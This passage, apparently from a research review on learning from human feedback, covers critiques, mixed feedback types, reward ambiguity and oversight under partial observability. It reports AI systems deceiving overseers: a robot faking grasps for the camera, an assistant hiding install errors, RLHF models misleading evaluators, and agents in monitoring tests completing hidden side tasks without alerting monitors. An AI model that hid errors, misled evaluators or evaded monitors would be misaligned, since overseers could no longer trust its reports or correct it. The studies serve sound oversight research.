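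The less obvious weakness is that a model may learn little even from its successes. A language model represents a problem internally as a long list of numbers, and training can change this representation in many directions. The researchers show that successes may provide information about only a few of these directions, and often nearly all of it concerns a single one. If an agent's few successful runs all involved simple invoices, rewarding them would teach it little about handling difficult ones. Predicting critiques can provide information about some of the missing directions if the critiques cover enough different problems. The proof describes the start of training in a simplified setting with a fixed set of attempts, so it explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

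The experiments compared both methods to GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same problem against one another. The figures below are for first attempts, made without a critique.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, reward only | Revise and imitate | Predict the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
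| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, after training on DAPO problems | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on puzzles and smaller in mathematics, where the AIME improvement was about one extra problem in 30. The Binary Matrix result overstates the benefit of the new methods, because ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts with critiques already reached 95 percent.

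The content of the critiques did matter, since the revise-and-imitate method did considerably worse when the researchers replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. However, the critic was an AI model with 235 billion parameters, and the learner had only 8 billion. The experiments therefore show what a small model can learn from a much stronger critic, whereas a person overseeing a more capable system is the weaker of the two.

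### Rewriting instructions instead of retraining

Critiques can also improve a system whose parameters stay fixed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name in which a language model reads records of an AI system's attempts, works out which instructions caused the failures and rewrites them. The model also reads details that would normally be reduced to a score, such as the error message behind a mark of zero. The method tests each new set of instructions on a few examples and keeps it if the score improves. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percent on average and used up to 35 times fewer attempts.

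*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) combines critiques with pairwise comparisons. An evaluator compares a new version of a text with the best one so far, picks the better and explains why. The better version is kept, and the explanation is added to a record that guides the next revision, even when the new version loses. The researchers compare this to being told which way is uphill, rather than only whether the last step went up or down. In theory, the advantage over comparisons alone grows with the number of things that could be changed, but the proof relies on idealized feedback.

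Feedback Descent and GEPA performed about equally well on four tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, averaging 62.4 and 61.3, compared with 51.1 for GRPO. But when Song and colleagues tried Feedback Descent on their own tasks, it solved 5.5 percent of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, no better than the untrained model. On LitBench, though, it scored 8.25, well above GRPO.

These results are compatible. A model can learn what makes a good story from better instructions, but a small model apparently couldn't gain the skill to solve logic puzzles that way and needed a change to its parameters. A firm could add the rule about phoning suppliers to the invoice agent's instructions immediately. If the agent can't reconcile the accounts even with clear instructions, it probably needs training.

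### Faults the critic does not understand

A critic can describe only the faults it recognizes. *TraceForge* (2026) encountered this limit when training a critic to distinguish real records of a model's reasoning from another model's imitations. The first critic was smaller than the imitating model. Within a few hundred training steps, it had learned superficial shortcuts. It still scored well on test examples, but it gave the imitating model nothing to learn from. Making the critic at least as large as the imitating model solved the problem.

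A critic can also share the weaknesses of the system it reviews. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), most of the models tested were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning about audio than in other models' reasoning. *DeepCritic* (2025) notes that AI critiques of mathematical solutions often just repeat the reasoning they are supposed to check. The smaller models that critiqued photographs sometimes praised a fault. When one photographer wondered whether a blur was a mistake, people explained what had caused it, while the models described it as effective selective focus.

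Finding a fault often takes less ability than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. This advantage doesn't extend to every task. Evaluating a plan to deal with climate change, for example, may raise economic questions as hard as the original problem.

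An overseer can also check many criticisms she could not have made herself. If an AI critic reports that a payment in step 14 went to an account missing from the supplier list, she can confirm it in seconds, even if she would never have thought to look. Some researchers propose having two systems criticize each other's claims before a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out.

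If neither the overseer nor the critic recognizes a fault, written critiques will not reveal it. Researchers can plant faults to measure how often this happens, but only for the kinds of fault they think to plant.

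## Can more feedback, or a mix of kinds, make up for what one kind misses?

When one kind of feedback misses a fault, the overseer can give more of it or add a different kind. Larian and colleagues compared four kinds and found that the best one depends on how much feedback the overseer can give. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions most, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

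### Small and unlimited budgets

The main example is a small grid with white and grey cells. A reward function is a pair of weights, one for each colour, so each one is a point on a disc. Suppose the overseer prefers a path that crosses two more white cells and one fewer grey cell than the alternative. Then twice the white weight minus the grey weight must be at least zero, which rules out half of the disc. Another comparison cuts the disc at a different angle and leaves a wedge. A narrower wedge leaves less doubt about what the overseer wants.

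A demonstration makes many cuts, because the demonstrator chose one move over the others at every cell. On this grid, a single demonstration left only a thin wedge. The first comparison left a wide wedge, but later ones narrowed it steadily, and after 15 to 20 uses comparisons nearly matched demonstrations. Additional corrections and stops soon added little, because they mostly repeated earlier cuts.

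The proof that comparisons eventually outperform the other signals treats those signals as restricted comparisons. A demonstration compares the best run with others from the same starting point. A correction compares two runs from the same starting point, and a stop compares a run with the same run cut short. Someone who compares every possible pair of runs makes all of these comparisons and more, so her wedge can't be wider. The proof also assumes that at least one of the extra comparisons adds something new, which makes her wedge narrower.

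| Signal | Rank with five uses | Rank with unlimited uses | What error-free, unlimited use still leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 | The scale of the rewards, since doubling them all changes no choice |
| Correction | 3 | 2 | Whether a run from one starting point is better than a run from another |
| Demonstration | 1 | 3 | Which of two imperfect runs is worse |
| Stop | 4 | 4 | Which of two runs is better, if both beat standing still |

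The ranking of corrections, demonstrations and stops comes from the example grid, not from the proof. Also, no overseer could come close to providing unlimited comparisons. The invoice agent has 6²⁰ possible runs, which make about 7 × 10³⁰ pairs. Most of those comparisons would be redundant, but the useful ones may involve runs that the agent would never produce by itself.

The order can also change when the feedback concentrates on what matters most. In a second set of grids, some cells contained lava, which carried by far the largest penalty. When Larian and colleagues picked feedback at random, stops taught the system more than comparisons did. Most stops came just before the robot entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. An overseer of the invoice agent might learn more from a few well-timed stops than from many random pairs of runs, since any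 particular fault would rarely appear in one run of a pair and not the other.

### Reward functions that no amount of feedback separates

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what remains uncertain about a reward function even after infinite feedback. They describe each kind of feedback as a function that turns a reward function into data. If two reward functions produce the same data, no learning method can distinguish them from that data alone.

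Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999, every state of the task has a number Φ, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ changes as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose Φ is 2 while a supplier's details are open on the agent's screen and 0 otherwise. Ignoring γ, the agent gains 2 points when it opens the details and loses them when it closes them, so its total for the run doesn't change. Potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, so demonstrations of the best behaviour can't reveal this change to the reward function and don't need to.

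Skalse and colleagues judge ambiguity about the reward function by its effect on decisions. If every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same decision, the system can use any of them. Ambiguity becomes a problem when those reward functions lead to the same decisions during training but different ones later.

This can happen when a system moves to a new environment. Suppose the invoice agent's reward depends on the minutes it saves and the checks it skips. At the first firm, each check takes one minute, and runs differ only in how many checks they skip. The overseer's true weights are +2 for each minute saved and −5 for each check skipped, so skipping a check loses 3 points. It would also lose 3 points with weights of +4 and −7, so feedback from this firm can't distinguish the two reward functions.

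At a second firm, each check takes two minutes. Skipping one loses 1 point overall under the true weights (2 × 2 − 5) but gains 1 point under the other weights (2 × 4 − 7), so an agent that had learned the other weights would start skipping checks. One error-free comparison at the second firm would rule out those weights, even though a million more at the first firm would not.

The example is a case of Larian and colleagues' theorem that even unlimited feedback from one environment can be ambiguous. To prove it, they list every way two runs in the first environment can differ, then look for a change to the weights that affects none of those differences. If the second environment allows a new kind of difference, at least one such change will affect that difference.

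They also developed a method that first selects a few environments that expose different aspects of the reward function, then selects feedback within them. On simple grids, a system taught this way with any of the four signals behaved perfectly in layouts it had never seen. With the same amount of randomly chosen feedback, it still made serious mistakes. On the lava grids, the method needed about 6 environments for demonstrations and 12 for stops. However, the simulated teacher already knew the correct reward function and every training layout. A human overseer would have to guess which environments would expose a misunderstanding.

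### A claimed limit on what more labels can do

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) argues that collecting more labels can't reduce a system's errors below a certain floor. Cao models feedback as a two-stage channel in which the overseer forms a judgement and then expresses it. The information that gets through can't exceed the capacity of the narrower stage, so adding a comment box helps little if the overseer never read the log.

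The floor comes from *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory. Suppose the overseer wants one of M equally likely alternatives, and the system has to identify which. If the feedback carries C bits about the answer, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

Cao's full version also accounts for how serious a wrong answer is. With a million alternatives (M), log₂ M is about 19.9. A yes-or-no answer that is right 75 percent of the time carries at most 0.19 bits, so the error rate is at least 1 − 1.19/19.9, or 94 percent.

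The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that more labels can't lower the floor. But the number is absent because Cao assumes the system receives only one label per goal, with each goal newly drawn. That would fit a service whose users all want different things and each leave one rating, but not an overseer who gives many labels about the same goal.

If the goal stays the same, m labels can carry up to 0.19m bits about it, so more labels lower the minimum chance of error set by Fano's inequality. That minimum is 85 percent after 10 labels, 47 percent after 50, and zero after 100, when the inequality no longer rules out a perfect answer.

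A hundred labels may not be enough, but a simple procedure can work with 500. Twenty yes-or-no questions can identify one of a million alternatives, and the system could ask each question 25 times and accept the majority answer. If the overseer's errors are independent, each majority answer is wrong 0.34 percent of the time, and all 20 are right about 93 percent of the time. Asking each question 51 times takes 1,020 labels and raises the success rate to about 99.9 percent.

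More feedback doesn't correct an error that the overseer makes every time. Suppose one of the 20 questions is whether the agent may open files outside its own folder, and she always says its runs look fine because she never checks which files it opened. Her feedback can then settle only the other 19 questions, however much of it she gives. That leaves two alternatives, and if they are equally likely, the system's error rate can't fall below 50 percent. If the system also treats her errors as independent, more feedback will make it increasingly confident that she has no objection.

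There can be a level of error that more labels won't reduce, but Cao's proof doesn't establish one for a fixed goal. It assumes that label errors are independent of each other, and independent errors average out when the goal stays the same.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated the chance of a good outcome. With some strong biases, even unlimited demonstrations could not identify the true reward function, because every reward function tested explained the person's behaviour about equally well. Adjusting the assumed error rate did not solve the problem in these cases.

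### Learning from several signals at once

A second kind of feedback can make up for what the first misses if it draws on information the first left out. If the overseer never looks at which files the agent opened, adding star ratings to her comparisons won't help, but a stop button that she presses when she sees a file-access alert might.

Most of the evidence on combining kinds of feedback comes from simulated overseers, which are programs that use the true reward function to generate demonstrations, choices or ratings, usually with some random errors. This lets researchers measure exactly how well a system has learned, but the simulations leave out boredom, misunderstood questions and the tendency to overlook the same thing in every kind of feedback, unless someone programs them in.

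*MAVRL* used such overseers to study four kinds of feedback. Demonstrations made the system confident about rewards along the expert's path but left it uncertain about large areas. Comparisons covered more of the environment but could make the system overvalue places it often passed through on the way to the goal. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings. Stops again mainly showed which areas to avoid.

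The system combines them with Bayes' theorem:

P(r | all feedback) ∝ P(r) × P(comparisons | r) × P(demonstrations | r) × P(ratings | r) × P(stops | r).

For instance, if the comparisons make one reward function three times less likely relative to another, and the demonstrations make it four times less likely, together they make it 12 times less likely. Nobody has to decide how much weight to give each signal. But the multiplication assumes that the signals' errors are independent once the reward function is known. If the overseer ignores file access in both her demonstrations and her comparisons, the system counts the same omission twice.

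In the main experiments, the system that learned from all four signals received more feedback in total. On the grids, it had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while the others had only one or two of these sets. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which every system received the same amount of feedback, 64 pieces on the grids and 256 on a simulated spacecraft landing. In the table, random behaviour scores 0 and a system trained on the true reward function scores 100.

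| Task | Best single signal | All four, with more feedback | Best single signal, equal budget | Best pair, equal budget | All four, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84 (stops) | 100 | 62 (ratings) | 99 (demonstrations and ratings) | 62 |
| Sparse grid | 95 (demonstrations) | 100 | 70 (comparisons) | 88 (demonstrations and ratings) | 53 |
| Trap grid | 78 (comparisons) | 95 | 75 (comparisons) | 76 (comparisons and ratings) | 46 |
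| Spacecraft landing | 116 (demonstrations) | 94 | 116 (demonstrations) | 101 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112 |

With extra feedback, the full mixture beat each signal used alone on all three grids. With the same amount of feedback, it never beat the best single signal, and it did much worse on the Trap grid. Spreading 64 pieces of feedback over four signals apparently left too little of each. A well-chosen pair often did better, although results varied so much between repetitions that small differences mean little.

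The equal budgets also count a demonstration and a rating as one piece of feedback each, although a demonstration usually takes a person longer to give. The researchers searched for the best split of each budget by testing the results against the true reward function, which a developer would not have.

When the researchers made the robot's movements on the grids less predictable after training, behaviour based on all four signals also deteriorated more slowly than behaviour based on one. This fits the idea that a different environment exposes whatever a single signal left uncertain.

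The benefit of mixing kinds of feedback depends on which kinds a system uses and how it combines them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of simulated feedback and averaged their scores. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average worked as well as the best single reward model. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, it did no better than a typical single model, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain models did not reliably fix this, but preliminary experiments suggested that using only some of the models could work better than using all six.

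Averaging reward models is difficult partly because they can use different scales. If one model's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, the second will determine the result in almost every case. In *MAVRL*, averaging separately trained models scored 55 on the Cliff grid and 47 on the Trap grid, compared with 100 and 95 for learning from all the signals together.

### Signals that are less reliable than they seem

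A mixture can also protect a system from bad feedback. In another *MAVRL* experiment, one signal was much noisier than the system assumed. When the noisy signal was comparisons, ratings or stops, the mixture kept at least 90 percent of its performance on the Cliff and Sparse grids. Systems that relied only on the noisy signal did much worse, in one case scoring 20 instead of 80.

Bad demonstrations were far more damaging. They reduced the mixture's score from 100 to 38 on the Cliff grid and from 100 to 50 on the Sparse grid, about as much as corrupting all four signals at once. The system had received only one demonstration on each grid. It modeled the demonstrator as a near-expert (β = 10 in the exponential choice rule), but the demonstrator moved almost at random (β = 0.1). The damage was probably this large because the system treated every step of the demonstration as strong evidence about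 the reward function.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains why overestimating β is so harmful. Suppose the overseer mistakenly prefers a run that is 2 points worse by her own standards. If the system assumes β is 1, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 12 percent. If it assumes β is 5, the probability is about one in 22,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward function.

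Underestimating β is safer than overestimating it because the system then learns more cautiously from each answer. Also, if the overseer never errs, the true reward function remains among the best fits whatever β the system assumes. The researchers therefore recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate.

A better estimate of β can sometimes help even when the choice rule is wrong. In simulations, fitting β to a person's past behaviour improved learning from people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, but not from people who were too optimistic. Even where it helped, a system with an exact model of the bias usually did considerably better.

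### Choosing what to ask for next

Jeon and colleagues let a simulated system choose its next kind of feedback by expected information gain. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the system knew little about the reward function, and comparisons were best later, for settling the remaining details. This matches what Larian and colleagues found about small and large budgets.

The best order also depends on how reliable the person is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* simulated a person whose reliability, β, was the same for demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations were the most informative signal when β was high, but comparisons were better when it was low. A careless demonstrator can choose from a huge number of runs, most of which reveal little about what she wants. A comparison limits her to two runs, which the system picks so that her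 choice will be informative. Starting with demonstrations is therefore a poor rule for an overseer who performs the task badly.

A wrong estimate of β can then make the system ask for the wrong kind of feedback and also misread the answers. In the researchers' calibration study, seven people answered comparisons and gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Estimating each person's β from other tasks improved learning from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the system could choose between the two. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere, but this is one of the few tests with real people in which the system chose the kind of feedback.

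The system can also choose which situations to ask about. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, gave a system a large record of past behaviour but showed it the rewards for only a few situations. The most useful rewards kept the system on the best path or helped it return after a mistake. When the rewards were well chosen, the system performed almost as well as possible with far fewer of them than full supervision would require. For the invoice agent, this suggests asking the overseer to judge steps that follow an error as well as those in a clean run.

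Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, developed a rule for choosing such situations, which looks for ones that are both uncertain and likely to lead somewhere valuable. A system that considers only uncertainty may use its questions on situations that good behaviour would never reach. Asking only about situations that seem to lead to success has a different risk, because the system's current idea of success may be wrong and cause it to miss better options. With few labels, the method performed nearly as well as with full feedback, but the labels in both studies were correct rewards, not human judgements.

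Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the system's shortfall from the best possible behaviour:

shortfall ≤ error due to gaps in the recorded data + error due to uncertainty about rewards.

More labels, or better-chosen ones, can reduce only the second part. Like demonstrations, labels on a fixed set of logs can't show the invoice agent how to handle a situation that doesn't appear in those logs.

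## What happens when the overseer cannot see the fault?

The simulated overseers in most of those studies knew everything the system had done. Real overseers often see only part of it, and they can't report a fault they haven't seen, however detailed their feedback is.

In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. Real and false grasps looked alike from that angle, so people could not have told them apart by comparing more clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge while people still chose between two clips.

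Some newer robots also describe in words what they are doing, but the descriptions can be wrong. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) checked the written reasoning of a model that controls a robot. Its statements were correct 94.4 percent of the time about which object it was dealing with, but only 69.3 percent of the time about whether it had grasped the object.

### Judging a guess about what happened

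Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF does when the overseer sees only part of the system's behaviour. In their model, feedback works like this:

1. The system completes a run.
2. The overseer sees a record of the run, such as a log. Several different runs could have produced the same record.
3. She estimates how likely each of those runs is.
4. She averages their values, weighted by these probabilities, and prefers the record with the higher average.
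5. The reward model treats her choice as if she had seen the whole run.

The reward model therefore learns the apparent value of each run instead of its true value:

apparent value = Σ P(run | record) × true value of that run.

The overseer estimates a run's value from its record, taking into account every run she thinks could have produced that record. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest estimated value. Lang and colleagues define two possible failures by comparing the system's behaviour with the truly best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the system's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour would, and the overseer overestimates its value more. In *overjustification*, the system's behaviour has less true value than the best behaviour, and the overseer underestimates its value less. They prove that if each run always produces the same record, and the behaviour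 with the highest estimated value is not truly the best, training will lead to at least one of these failures. Neither definition requires the system to intend to deceive.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1 point to the user, and a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, and hiding the error message subtracts 1 more. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the assistant either stopped after installing the driver or hid a failed attempt.

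Suppose the installation works half the time, and the user considers the two explanations for a silent log equally likely. If the assistant hides errors, a success is worth 11 points and a failure is worth −5, so the true average is 3.0. But after a failure, the user sees a silent log and values it at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping early and −5 for a hidden failure. The apparent average is therefore 4.5. The table also gives the values for a case in which the installation works only 10 percent of the time and the user is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure.

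| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, the assistant should stop, but stopping looks suspicious. It learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message proves that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student who describes last week's work in such detail that the weekly meeting has no time left to discuss what to do next.

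Greater suspicion would solve the problem in the first case, because honest logging looks best to a user who is more than 83 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure. But if the installation has less than a one-in-three chance of working, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right behaviour, because the user rewards hidden errors when trusting and pointless attempts when suspicious.

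### What modelling the overseer's view can repair

The system could instead model what the user sees and how she interprets it. If the model shows that she dislikes silent logs because she suspects hidden failures, the system need not infer that she dislikes an assistant that stops early. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated choices in four cases, including the two above. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong behaviour in all four, while modelling the user's view led to the right behaviour in three.

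It failed in the first case in the table, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The user's choices therefore reveal only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. If she thinks both kinds are equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits her choices as well as 0 for a success with honest logging and 20 for a success with errors hidden. A system that settles on the second pair will hide errors. More comparisons can't rule this out, because both pairs predict the same choices. It succeeded in the second case, but the same kind of ambiguity remained, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

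The method also requires knowing what the user believes when she sees each record, and these beliefs can differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The proof doesn't cover other cases. They point out that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so a practical system would have to model their expectations about the features they care about.

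### People misled after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested people who had too little time to check everything. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

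The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one for each task. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot website. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

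| Task and source of reward | Human judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' actual accuracy barely improved. People spent at least as long checking after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and slightly longer on the programs afterwards. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

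Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks and did not compare evaluators of different abilities. They also asked evaluators only whether each output was correct, so more detailed feedback might have been more reliable.

A more serious objection comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages to under 500 tokens. They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

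Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in one of the three settings, the questions with general preferences. They used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would have approved the new model's remaining mistakes.

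*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from some of the original researchers. They argued that many companies still cut off long inputs, and that withholding the passage reproduces the situation of people who have no time to read it.

Each side could be right about its own setting. The human results show that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but these results are weak evidence about RLHF in general, because a model that can't find the right answer has little to learn except how to sound convincing. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

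*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found an effect in the same direction as the original study, though its size varied a lot between tests. In one called Marketplace, RLHF greatly increased evaluators' satisfaction, but it also increased unverified claims by 55.6 percent and *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements, by 57.8 percent. On questions testing political neutrality, it increased both by only about 4 percent.

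### Results and steps

An overseer who can't see a fault may need to see a different part of the system's work. The table compares four things she could be shown about the invoice agent.

| What she sees | What it can reveal | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Wrong balances and payments | How the agent produced them |
| Each step | Skipped checks and forbidden files | The agent's reasons, and any step missing from the record |
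| The written reasoning | What the agent was trying to do, possibly before it acts | Anything that influenced the agent but that it did not write down |
| Internal activity | Signs of a fault that the agent never put into words | Anything researchers don't know how to recognize |

*Outcome supervision* judges only the final answer, while *process supervision* judges each step. Researchers first compared them mainly in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that both methods led to similar numbers of correct answers to school mathematics problems, and that outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But getting the reasoning right required feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. In their best system, 3.4 percent of correct answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with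 14.0 percent in the best earlier system.

The following year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They used reward models to pick the best of many attempts at competition problems. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for one trained on final answers.

Developers then shifted from process supervision toward automatic checks of final answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had tried step-level reward models for its reasoning model R1 without success. It found steps hard to define in general reasoning and hard to label reliably at scale, and the model being trained could exploit a reward model's mistakes. Checking final answers avoids these problems, but it doesn't discourage faulty steps that lead to correct answers.

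Knowing the right answer doesn't seem to help with such steps either. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI monitors written solutions to check, with and without a trusted answer. The trusted answer raised the share of errors the monitors caught by 30 percentage points when the solution ended in a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that it helped when a faulty solution ended in the right one.

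In another test, the researchers gave the monitors a false "trusted" answer that conflicted with a sound solution. The monitors then flagged many more sound solutions, and in 83 percent of the newly flagged cases they placed the error at a specific step in the middle. A monitor can therefore give a precise location for an error that does not exist.

### What people get from reading the reasoning

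Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people spot flaws in this reasoning. Each of 800 people read one AI judgement about a moral situation, with its reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They flagged 69 percent of chains with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 percent of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5 percent of chains with no error.

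People detected contradictions better than missing steps, with a sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in the reasoning AI models normally produce. An overseer who reads the invoice agent's reasoning may therefore be more likely to notice an inconsistent account of a check than to notice that the agent never mentions a check. A confident tone made people less likely to flag errors, although it barely changed how much they said they trusted the system. People may do better in accounting than on moral questions, which have no agreed answers.

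Clearer formatting doesn't necessarily help people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented reasoning in six formats to 50 people, some of it with an inserted error. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats led them to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often, and sometimes led people who were unwilling to check the work to trust it highly.

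### What AI monitors get from it

AI monitors can read far more reasoning than people can, and seeing it often helps them considerably. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had agents work on a software task while trying to complete a second task without alerting a monitor. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent runs. When OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the second task, monitors that saw only its actions and outputs caught it 52 percent of the time on average, while monitors that also saw its reasoning caught it 80 percent.

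If the same rates applied to the invoice agent, with faults in 2 percent of runs, letting the monitor see the agent's reasoning would raise the information in each verdict from about 0.02 to 0.05 bits. In 1,000 runs, the monitor would catch 16 of the 20 faulty ones instead of 10, with 49 false alarms in either case.

Seeing the agent's reasoning made less difference to monitors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and monitors already caught it very often without them. The tests used only six main tasks and nine second tasks. Nobody had trained the agents to conceal their reasoning, so the figures may not apply to agents that conceal theirs.

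A model's final answer can also leave out an influence that appears in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints. When a model acknowledged a hint's influence in its reasoning, it left this out of its answer 55.4 percent of the time. Models rarely mentioned a hint only in the answer (0.5 percent). In 11.8 percent of cases, they acknowledged the hint in neither place, so reading everything the model wrote would not have revealed it.

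*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that pass text through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than those that saw the reasoning. In several examples from one model, more passes made the answer shorter and removed explanations that were still in the reasoning.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes when reasoning can help at all. A necessary condition is that

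I(reasoning; output | prompt) > 0,

meaning that the reasoning tells a reader something about the output that the prompt alone does not. If the invoice agent wrote "I will process this invoice carefully" before every run, the condition would fail. Meeting it isn't sufficient, because the reasoning may be informative about the wrong thing, or the monitor may be unable to interpret it.

A model's reasoning can mislead its monitor. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found cases in which a monitor correctly flagged an answer when shown only the answer, but accepted it after reading the model's justification. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* likewise found that current monitors often do better with less information. These results suggest having one monitor judge the actions alone and another judge them with the reasoning, then investigating any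 disagreement.

Developers may be able to make models' reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to keep information in their reasoning that helps distinguish one output from another, while discouraging them from giving words private meanings. After this training, monitors that read the reasoning predicted the models' behaviour better on three safety benchmarks.

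### Reading internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain information that is missing from its output. Researchers can look for it with a *probe*, a small program that learns to recognize a property, such as whether an answer is wrong, from the numbers inside the model.

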